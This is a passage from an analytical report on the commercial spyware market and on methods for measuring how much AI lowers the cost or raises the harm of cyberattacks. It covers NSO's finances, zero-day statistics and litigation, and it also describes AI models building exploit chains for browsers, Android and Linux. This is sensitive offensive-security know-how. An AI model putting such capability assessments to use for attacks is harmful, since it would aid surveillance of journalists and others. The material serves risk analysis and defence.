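In the case documents, Meta estimated that NSO made a profit of between $21.31 million and $40.24 million on the WhatsApp flaw, depending only on how much research spending was counted against the $61.71 million in revenue. That implies costs of between $21.5 million and $40.4 million, or 35% to 65% of revenue. There is no single correct cost for one exploit, because NSO's researchers presumably also spent time on flaws that led nowhere, and some of their work could be reused against other apps.

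The prices that exploit brokers advertise don't solve this problem. A broker publishes a high maximum to attract sellers, and may rarely or never pay it. The price also leaves out what the vendor spends turning an exploit into a product that works reliably on many phone models.

A vendor also has to keep replacing exploits. WhatsApp's lawyers told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that NSO had used three installation methods, and that each time WhatsApp blocked one, deliberately or through an unrelated software change, NSO returned with another. In its *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (October 2025), the court agreed that NSO had deliberately designed around WhatsApp's fixes. Tamir Gazneli, NSO's head of research and development, answered "this is our business" when a lawyer asked whether the company still put effort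 into getting around WhatsApp's security.

None of this made NSO reliably profitable. CTech's *NSO seeks new trial after $168 million jury verdict in WhatsApp case* reports losses of $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and a bank balance that fell from $8.8 million to $5.1 million. Yaron Shohat, the chief executive, testified that the company was struggling to keep its head above water, though he had a reason to exaggerate because he was arguing against a large penalty.

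A loss-making vendor might keep any saving on research to stay in business, but competition would push prices down. In another transcript from Meta (2025), a lawyer asks Shohat whether NSO's reputation depends on zero-click access to many Android devices, and he answers that it depends on how NSO's ability compares with others'. According to Courthouse News' *Israeli spyware program takes center stage in trial over WhatsApp hacks* (2025), he believes competitors now have similar capabilities. Prices would be more likely to fall if several vendors cut their costs at once than if only NSO did. The effect of research savings on the cost of a whole operation depends on research's share of that cost, which the next section calculates.

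### Zero-days found in use in 2025

Google's annual count of zero-days shows how often spyware vendors and other attackers lose exploits after being caught using them. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Every flaw in the 2025 data now has a fix.

Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to some type of attacker. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that spyware vendors definitely or probably used 18. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) counts 15 firm attributions, so the other three are probable.

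| Attacker | Firm | Probable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Criminals seeking money | not separated here | not separated here | 9 |
| Unattributed | – | – | 48 |

The vendors lead state groups by only three zero-days, while 48 remain unattributed, so the ranking could easily be wrong for 2025 as a whole. Clément Lecigne, a Google security engineer, also told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks sell mainly to states. Governments are therefore behind most of the zero-days in both groups, whether they build the exploits or buy them.

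The number of flaws also doesn't measure how many attacks took place, or even how many ways there were to break into a phone. Charrier and colleagues found several exploit chains in 2025 that used three or more flaws. At three per chain, 18 flaws would make only six chains, and a single chain might infect one person or thousands. Zero-days in mobile devices rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because researchers recovered more complete chains than before. The same three-flaw chain adds three to the total if a defender finds every flaw, but only one if the defender finds a single flaw.

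Longer chains suggest that phones have become more expensive to hack. As makers add defences, attackers often need more flaws to reach the same data, and losing any one of them can break the chain. The evidence from browsers is similar but weaker. Browser flaws fell below 10% of the total, which Google attributes partly to better defences and partly to attackers getting better at hiding. To the extent that better hiding explains the fall, it is little evidence that browsers have become more expensive to hack.

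### How exploits get cheaper without AI

Once someone has built a working exploit, other attackers can buy, copy or share it without having to find the flaw themselves. The cost per attacker then falls, even if developing the exploit costs as much as before.

DarkSword, a set of exploits that can take full control of an iPhone, is a recent example. According to a summary of Google's findings in *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, several spyware vendors and suspected state groups have used it since at least November 2025, in separate campaigns against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The summary doesn't explain how they all got the same exploits. They could have bought them from one supplier or got them from each other, and neither would require AI. A newcomer with DarkSword could start attacking iPhones without any technical progress of its own.

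Charrier and colleagues describe something similar among Chinese state groups. These groups used to guard their zero-days closely, but a growing number now exploit the same flaws around the time they become public. Google attributed at least 10 zero-days to Chinese groups in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. It infers that the groups may have become faster at both developing exploits and sharing them. AI might have helped speed up development, but faster sharing could come from better organisation, and we can't tell the two apart from the count.

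Theft can also lower the cost of finding vulnerabilities. In one Chinese espionage campaign in 2025, the attackers went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and internal development documents. Google warns that they could use this material to find new flaws in the companies' products. Access to source code can save researchers much of the work of reverse engineering. If those attackers later produce more zero-days, an outside observer might credit AI for an increase that came from the stolen material.

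### Sanctions, licences and lawsuits

Many obstacles to spyware are legal, financial or political, and better exploits do little to remove them. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The Record reports that NSO then defaulted on $500 million of debt, and its creditors foreclosed in 2023. Some investors promised not to invest in spyware.

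The sanctions evidently made it harder to finance a spyware company, but they didn't stop the companies from operating. Candiru's spyware reached Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025, several years after the listing. Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa had also kept operating under sanctions (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator*, 2025). Sanctions may still have prevented attacks by vendors that never found funding, but there would be no record of those attacks.

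Export licences give the vendor's home government some control over who can buy. Israel has refused NSO some of the licences it wanted, according to VSquare, but has also used spyware sales to build ties with other countries. A licensing authority with diplomatic aims may well approve a customer that a human rights assessment would reject. Licences also do little to protect people abroad. Israel bars NSO from selling to Syria, yet CTech found 11 people in Syria on the list of WhatsApp targets, presumably because customers elsewhere had targeted them.

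Lawsuits can be expensive for spyware vendors. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, but Judge Phyllis Hamilton later cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. Higher ratios require conduct that is "particularly egregious", and Hamilton held that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to judge whether NSO's conduct qualified. She left open the possibility that a later court would allow a higher ratio.

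Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit Against Spyware* (2025) gives the final judgment against NSO as $4,447,190. That is less than one European government paid for 15 places, but it is most of the $5.1 million that NSO had in the bank in 2024, so the amount isn't trivial for the company in its present state.

The injunction may matter more than the money. Hamilton's order bars NSO from reverse-engineering WhatsApp or creating accounts on it, and requires NSO to delete code related to the platform. NSO warned that an injunction could force it out of business. However, the order covers only WhatsApp, and exempts NSO's government customers because they weren't parties to the case. NSO appealed, and the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief in the appeal in May 2026 (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). A month later, Schneier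 reported that WhatsApp had caught NSO phishing its users in breach of the injunction (*NSO Group Hacking WhatsApp Despite Court Order*, 2026). If so, NSO was willing to risk the penalty for violating the injunction, even after warning that complying could put it out of business.

Individual victims rarely have the means to sue, as Villegas Bravo (2025) points out in *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*. WhatsApp had Meta's money behind it and still needed six years to get a verdict against NSO. Apple dropped its own case against NSO to avoid exposing its security work. Litigation can also put pressure on the people who investigate spyware. Just Security describes NSO's repeated attempts to obtain evidence from Citizen Lab, which wasn't a party to WhatsApp's case. *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026), a law article that uses NSO as its case study, explores what lawsuits could achieve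 and concludes that neither domestic regulation nor international norms have meaningfully constrained vendors.

### Exposure, deniability and political will

An exposed vendor loses the exploit and may also lose customers, lenders or licences. It can sometimes avoid these other losses by changing its name, as Candiru did when it became Integrity Labs. An expert quoted by The Record expects that NSO may disappear while its software continues under another name.

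Government customers have more protection, since investigators can rarely tell which of them ran an attack. Governments are partly paying for this deniability, and other governments sometimes help preserve it. CTech cites a Guardian report that Israeli officials seized NSO documents to keep them out of American courts. An agency that built its own spyware might lose this cover, because investigators who recognised the code would suspect only that agency.

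Deniability matters most to governments that expect political damage if they are caught. Others may not care about being caught, or may not want to spy on journalists at all. These differences may be reflected in the WhatsApp list, which includes 423 people in Mexico, 100 in India and 82 in Bahrain, compared with 21 in Spain and 7 in France. France could afford more licences than Bahrain, so ability to pay doesn't explain where the targets were. But the comparison doesn't measure restraint, because France may have its own tools and a phone's location doesn't reveal who attacked it.

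## How uplift is defined and calculated

How much AI changes a whole attack depends on how the steps combine. Costs add up, so a saving on one item matters in proportion to its share of the total. Because the steps' chances of success multiply, one unlikely step can keep the whole attack unlikely to succeed even if AI helps with the others. Two published methods reflect this difference. Google DeepMind estimates how much AI cuts the cost of an attack, while SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, estimates how much AI adds to the expected harm.

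### Google DeepMind's cost method

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger of AI in hacking is a sharp drop in the money, time or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them. The DeepMind team compares its method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and the team wants to track the resources needed for a basket of typical attacks.

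The team chose attack types for the basket by analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with breach records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It favoured attacks that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. The seven types are phishing, malware, denial of service (swamping a website or network with traffic), interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and zero-day attacks.

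In the second stage, the team looked for bottlenecks by studying the timelines of past breaches and asking experts what share of the resources each phase of some historical attacks had taken. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a step is a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's estimated resources. Some such cut-off makes sense because an attacker who no longer has to spend anything on a 5% step still needs 95% of the original resources.

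The cost estimates are rough. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites earlier work in which estimates of the cost of offensive operations differed by a factor of a million. Much of that spread presumably comes from comparing very different operations. The DeepMind method needs only each step's share of the cost of one attack, which an expert may be able to judge without knowing the total in dollars.

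In the third stage, researchers test an AI system on tasks that match the bottlenecks. They can record how long the system takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The fourth stage combines these measurements into a "cost differential score", which is higher for systems that could make attacks much cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the score in words rather than with a formula, but a natural way to calculate it would be to multiply each step's share of the cost by the fraction AI saves on that step, then add up the results. They present their findings as success rates and a heatmap of potential savings.

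They tried the method on an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of them: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. (An earlier version of the paper reported 12, with two more easy challenges and no hard ones.) Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. They concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly let attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

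That model is now several generations out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. Converting scores into costs is a more lasting problem, because the saving depends on how the attacker works as well as on how often the AI succeeds. A 6% success rate on exploitation doesn't make exploits 6% cheaper. If an expert needs longer to check the AI's failed attempts than to do the work unaided, the AI saves no labour. But if a computer can check thousands of attempts automatically, even a 6% success rate could save most of it.

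### SaferAI's harm model

SaferAI's model measures harm instead of cost. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four quantities:

Expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

Their fully worked example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to restore them. They estimate that, without AI, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year on small and medium-sized firms, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. Multiplying these figures gives about $102 million in damage a year.

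Even the number of gangs depends on several guesses. The researchers started with roughly 700 ransomware groups and assumed that about 200 had the right size and skill, that 40% of those went after firms of this size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of what was left got in through a software flaw. This gives about 9 gangs, which they round to 10. Their plausible range is 1 to 40, so the number of gangs alone could change the total by a factor of 40.

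The full method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the four quantities, and break the probability of success into stages. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
3. Estimate the baseline from past attacks, mostly from years when AI could do little to help.
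4. Choose indicators of AI capability. The researchers used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that keeps track of the experts' uncertainty.

In the second step, the experts estimate each stage's chance of success, assuming the previous stage worked. The model can then multiply these chances without treating the stages as independent.

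The fifth step takes the most labour. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. For every quantity, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again. One scenario could require 50 such sets of estimates per expert, so the human study covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers.

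The sixth step uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from the range that one expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts to produce a spread of possible totals. For ransomware against small firms, using the simulated experts and the best AI of late 2025, the spread runs from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much. This spread reflects only what the experts believe, so the true figure could lie outside it if they share a mistake.

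### Volume, efficacy and target uplift

SaferAI distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the change in the number of attacks:

Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker at baseline × attackers at baseline)

Efficacy uplift is the change in the chance that an attack works:

Efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success at baseline

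A value of 1 means no change. In the simple multiplication, volume uplift times efficacy uplift gives the change in the number of successful attacks. Multiplying that result by the change in harm per success gives the change in total harm.

In an invented example, AI raises the number of ransomware gangs from 10 to 12 and the yearly attempts per gang from 200 to 250. Total attempts rise from 2,000 to 3,000, so volume uplift is 1.5. If the chance of success also rises from 6.4% to 9.6%, efficacy uplift is 1.5 as well, and the gangs succeed 2.25 times as often. If the damage per success stays the same, annual harm rises from about $102 million to $230 million.

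Target uplift means that AI lets attackers go after larger, richer or better-defended victims than before. Murray and colleagues assessed it by comparing scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the victim, as they have no simple formula for it. For ransomware, they found no clear sign that gangs would move from small firms to large ones. For sabotage of electricity utilities, the number of attackers going after large utilities rose relative to the number going after small ones, but successful attacks on the large ones grew by less.

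Target uplift is especially hard to calculate if the attacker couldn't attempt the attack before, because the baseline is zero and can't be divided by. Murray and colleagues recognise this as a different problem from estimating a relative change. It also arises with spyware, for example if a government that used to buy its tools starts building its own. An analyst would have to estimate directly how many governments would do this and how often they would attack, with no record of similar attacks.

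### What SaferAI found

The table lists the nine scenarios. The last column compares expected harm with the best AI of October 2025 against the baseline.

| Attack | Attacker | Typical target | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateur criminal | Small firm or regional bank | Up |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals | Small organisation with valuable data | Up |
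| Phishing to steal and sell passwords | One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized firm | Up |
| Denial of service | About ten professionals | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Up |
| Ransomware | About ten professionals | Small or medium-sized firm | Up |
| Ransomware | About ten professionals | Large firm | Down |
| Sabotage | Leading state-level institution | Regional electricity utility | Up |
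| Sabotage | Leading state-level institution | Large electricity utility | Up |
| Espionage | Top unit of a leading state | Aerospace and weapons contractor | Down |

AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The quantity that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but of the four, it was never attempts per attacker. Expected harm rose further when the researchers assumed the AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

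The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so it isn't surprising that seven of the nine showed uplift. That proportion isn't an estimate of how often AI helps attackers in general.

Espionage is the scenario closest to government spyware. The fall in expected harm in that scenario is weak evidence that AI hinders state spies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might slow down or mislead a top state unit, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Such ranges can leave out the few very large values that pull up an average, which lowers the average even if nobody thinks AI makes the attacker less effective. Murray and colleagues believe both effects contributed to the fall.

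The human and simulated experts also disagreed in the one scenario that both assessed. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans', but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted much more uplift overall, in places more than ten times as much. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the model understates uplift there. The human estimates aren't fully reliable either, since one expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account.

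The estimates are also higher because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond with new defences.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to prioritise. They are clearly right about the exact numbers, given a 200-fold range in the best-studied scenario. Comparisons also need care, because an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges can turn an increase into a decrease.

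### Cost shares and success rates

The arithmetic behind both methods is simple enough to try on a spyware vendor. For costs, the rule is:

Saving on the total = share of total spending × saving on that part

If a vendor spends $59 million of its roughly $120 million annual budget on research (about 49%), and AI halves the cost of that research, total spending falls by about 25%, to roughly $90 million. If AI makes research free, total spending falls by about half, because the vendor still spends $61 million on everything else.

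Both figures are best treated as assumptions. The research figure is somewhat above the $50 million budget reported for NSO. That budget would be 42% of the same total, and halving it would save 21%. The two figures may also count costs differently. A research budget might leave out rent or management time that the total includes. The total might be all the cash that left the company in a year, including legal fees and debt payments, rather than its operating costs. Either difference would change the 49%.

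The vendor could also keep spending $59 million on research and get twice as many exploits. Its total costs wouldn't fall, but it could replace lost exploits faster or support more phone models. An analyst who looked only at total spending would miss this, so the cost per working exploit is a better measure.

Suppose an attack has three links, A, B and C, which must all succeed. Each link's success rate assumes that the earlier links have worked.

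| Change | A | B | C | Whole attack | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | About 11 |
| A never fails | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| C succeeds twice as often | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 | About 6 |

Making A perfect raises the whole attack's success rate by only one percentage point, because A already rarely failed. Doubling C's success rate doubles the whole attack's success rate, even though C still fails more often than it works. Testing each link on its own could easily mislead. An AI system that never failed at A would look more impressive than one that failed at C 60% of the time, but the second would help the attacker far more.

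Costs and success rates can point to different bottlenecks. Exploit research takes a large share of an established spyware vendor's budget, but once the vendor has a reliable zero-click exploit, its customers may seldom fail. AI could then cut the vendor's costs a lot while barely changing the success rate. A hack-for-hire crew is probably in the opposite position, since each extra message costs very little and most messages presumably fail. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues put more weight on likelihood than on cost because they think likelihood may work across more kinds of risk. For spyware, an analyst needs both measures, because likelihood alone could show no uplift even when vendors' costs fall sharply.

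### Applying the methods to spyware

Neither method lists a scenario with spyware on an individual's phone. SaferAI built its categories of target from American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as finance, energy and defence, and a freelance reporter doesn't belong to any of these. Lohn lists individuals as a separate class of target, but mentions theft and disinformation as the harms, not surveillance.

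The DeepMind basket comes closer because it includes phishing and zero-day attacks. Its examples of zero-day attacks are Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, and a flaw in a company's network security product. Rodriguez and colleagues mention civil society once, when they show how security testers might use the framework to imitate a real attacker. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state espionage group that targets NGOs, media organisations and activists, but they didn't estimate how much AI would help the group.

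Their list of bottlenecks for zero-day attacks is still useful for analyzing spyware. It includes finding a flaw, developing an exploit, keeping the flaw secret and choosing targets. A hacking challenge can test whether an AI system finds a flaw, but it can't easily test whether a spyware vendor's customers will expose the flaw by attacking the wrong person.

SaferAI's four quantities also fit spyware in principle. The attackers would be the government customers, and each person they try to infect would count as an attempt. But licences may cap how many people a customer can watch. If they do, volume uplift would be 1 even if AI gave a vendor twice as many exploits, unless the vendor also cut its prices, let customers watch more people or found new customers.

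Persistence is another difference. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a gang that fails against one small firm can move on to any other with the right weakness. A government that wants to read a particular critic's messages can't substitute someone else, and may keep trying, as happened to the radio director in Jordan. If each attempt has an independent 9% chance of success, ten attempts have a 61% chance of infecting the target at least once. Doubling the success rate to 18% raises that to 86%. Efficacy uplift per attempt is 2, but the chance of infecting this person rises by a factor of only about 1.4. Uplift per attempt can therefore overstate the extra danger to people a government badly wants to watch, though the full doubling applies to anyone it would try to hack only once.

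An analyst could deal with these problems by building a separate scenario for spyware. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an AI industry body, recommends stating a scenario's assumptions, including the attacker's skill and the tools and resources an attack requires. For spyware, the analyst would have to specify at least whether the attacker already has a working exploit, who pays for a replacement, and how many people the customer's licence covers.

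It isn't clear which method would be the better starting point. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so this is a fairly candid assessment of their own field. The paper lists risk coverage and model validation among the open questions. It focuses on catastrophic risks, so even good answers might not cover the hacking of individual journalists.

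### Putting a price on the harm

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and even deaths, but they count only financial losses, for simplicity and to keep their scenarios comparable. This is reasonable for ransomware, where the main losses are ransom payments and recovery costs, but it works badly for spyware.

Some of a victim's losses have a price, such as the cost of a new phone, a lawyer or a move abroad. Suppose these costs come to $4,000 for a hacked reporter. At $0.8 million per successful ransomware attack, the model would then count the hacking of 200 reporters as equal in harm to one successful ransomware attack on a small firm. Few people would accept that comparison, and the problem is that the model measures harm in dollars.

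The prices governments pay for spyware aren't a good substitute for a measure of harm to victims, because they reflect what access is worth to the government. The previous section's estimates ran from about $9,000 to $467,000 per person watched. If spyware became cheaper, the estimated harm per victim would fall even though the victims were no better off. Court awards have a similar problem. The compensation in WhatsApp's case against NSO works out at about $318 for each of the roughly 1,400 users targeted, but it went to WhatsApp, not the users.

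The harm to exposed sources is easier to value in money than the loss of silenced reporting, at least in theory. Governments already put a value on small changes in the risk of death when they decide whether a road safety measure is worth the money. An analyst could do the same for a source who faces dismissal, prison or violence. But the analyst would need to know how likely exposure is to lead to each outcome, and the forensic record almost never provides this. Valuing people by their lost earnings would also make a source in a poor country count for less than one in a rich country.

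To put a monetary value on silenced reporting, the analyst would have to know what journalists would otherwise have published. When El Faro lost its sources, part of the harm fell on readers who never learned what those sources would have revealed. An exposé might have saved public money, changed an election or come to nothing. Reporters who weren't hacked may also avoid a subject because they have heard what happened to a colleague. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method suits harms that spread through a chain of effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The intimidation of journalists seems to present the same difficulty.

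A better option is to count the harm without converting it into dollars. The method allows this because analysts can choose a unit that suits the risk. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, with no dollar value attached. For spyware, the counts could be people infected, months of access or sources identified. People could still disagree about how many months of access are as bad as one exposed source, but the disagreement would be explicit.

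Estimating uplift may not require putting a price on harm. If AI doesn't change the harm done by each infection, that harm appears in both the baseline and the AI estimate and cancels out when one is divided by the other. Total harm then changes by the same proportion as the number of successful infections. This doesn't hold if AI makes each infection more harmful, for example by helping an agency search years of stolen messages for the names of a reporter's sources.

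## Finding and exploiting flaws in phones and software

NSO's 140 researchers had to keep replacing exploits as other companies fixed the flaws behind them. The Atlantic Council argues in its May 2026 article that this difficulty has helped limit the spyware market. Only a few vendors have the talent to maintain a supply of zero-days for iOS, the iPhone's operating system.

The phone-security company iVerify says modern iPhones are hard to hack because they have many barriers. An attacker typically has to get through the browser engine, then the sandbox that keeps apps apart, then the kernel, the core of the operating system. A public community of hobbyists once did much of this work to free their own phones from Apple's restrictions. As the work got harder, it moved to commercial companies that kept their techniques secret.

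A flaw may only crash an app, so an attacker who finds one still has to turn it into an exploit that gives them control. iVerify thinks AI has made iPhone flaws easier to find, but not easier to exploit for anyone relying on public information, because the key techniques remain private. The Atlantic Council sees finding flaws as more of a bottleneck than iVerify does. If iVerify is right, a model that only finds flaws would do little for a newcomer, and progress in exploitation matters more.

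Some phone surveillance avoids this bottleneck. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that spyware posing as a support app targeted Italian iPhone users and stayed in Apple's store for six months. An app that the victim installs may not need an exploit chain, though it can usually access much less of the phone. Zero-days are the bottleneck for covert, complete access to an up-to-date phone, which is what Pegasus customers pay for.

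### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, which is twice NSO's reported annual research budget but has to cover far more software than NSO ever attacked.

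Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16. A flaw's age is weak evidence that it was hard to find, since perhaps nobody had looked closely. The FFmpeg case is more impressive because automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all the flaws, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering.

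The restriction was expected to be temporary. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that equally capable models would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By October, the security company XBOW had used a public OpenAI model to build a working three-flaw exploit chain for Chrome on Windows in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The headline's $250,000 figure refers to the value of the finished exploit, not the cost of making it. Google has fixed all three flaws.

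Since October, Anthropic has also let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Spyware vendors may be hard to screen out, because their researchers do much the same work as legitimate ones until the company sells the result.

### Better at exploiting, perhaps not at finding

Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as a breakthrough, so an outside review is useful. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them, and reached different conclusions about each.

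For exploitation, the reviewers combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, several of the early comparisons in which some sceptics found the two models equally good used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

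The most striking evidence on discovery is a count of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending much more on the search. If a company triples its spending and finds three times as many flaws, the new model may be no better per dollar than the old one. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is presumably easier once someone has shown that it exists, so AISLE's result doesn't prove that those models would have found the flaws themselves.

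A fairer test came from curl, a data-transfer program that experts and several AI tools had already checked thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five findings, and one was a real, low-severity flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says it is simply untrue that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check.

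Even if Mythos Preview doesn't find more flaws for the same money, it could save experts time. Epoch AI concludes that the model raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, partly because building a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Spyware developers would benefit from this as much as defenders would.

Spyware operators would also benefit from reliable exploits, because they may get only one attempt and a failure can expose the flaw. Cheng and colleagues describe a browser flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. One of the researchers behind the test had discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. This is evidence against iVerify's view that exploitation still depends on private knowledge, at least for browsers. However,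 it is only one case, and the software's source code is public.

### From laptops and servers to phones

None of this shows that an AI system can break into a current phone remotely. Epoch AI's index covers browsers, Linux, websites and simulated office networks, but has no test in which a model must take over a complete iPhone or Android phone. Some of the index is still relevant to phones, because Android is built on Linux and many Android apps display web pages with the same engine as Chrome.

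The kind of software also affects who gains. The Record reports that spyware vendors in 2025 mostly exploited flaws in mobile devices and browsers, while state espionage groups concentrated on equipment such as routers and firewalls. Progress in finding flaws in servers and network equipment would therefore help the state groups more directly. For civil society, progress on browsers is the better warning sign, because attacks on phones often start with a browser flaw.

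In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that a newer, unreleased model had built in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists the conditions each attack needed. Separately, the security company Calif used Mythos Preview to get past Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, a hardware protection against attacks that corrupt a device's memory. Memory corruption is behind many of the most sophisticated attacks on iPhones, according to Calif's account in Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026).

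| Developer | Software | Outcome | What separates it from a remote phone infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chrome on a Mac | Control outside the browser's sandbox after one page visit | A phone has different barriers |
| Anthropic | Safari | A website could read data from other sites where the user was signed in | No control of the phone itself |
| Anthropic | Android | Copying photos and other data off a locked phone | The attacker must have the phone |
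| Anthropic | Windows server | Crashing the server from a distance | No access to data; not a phone |
| Anthropic | Linux server | Full control from a distance, with no action by the user | Needs a particular server set-up; not a phone |
| Calif | Mac with Apple's M5 chip | Control of the operating system | Covers only the last barrier, and on a Mac |
| XBOW | Chrome on Windows | Running code on the computer | A phone has different barriers |

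The Safari and Android results are closer to the threats civil society faces than the more spectacular ones. Apple fixed the Safari flaw in a June update for iPhones and iPads. Until then, a malicious page could have read a journalist's email without any spyware on the phone. The Android attack would suit an agency that takes a critic's phone during questioning, as happened in Serbia. Anthropic says both flaws now have fixes.

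TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'* contrasts the five days Calif's work took with the five years Apple spent on the protection. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because Apple had to protect every program on the device, while Calif had to find only one way past the protection. It would be better to compare the five days with the time Calif's researchers would have needed without AI, but nobody has measured that. The result is indirectly relevant to iPhones, since the A19 chip in recent models has the same protection.

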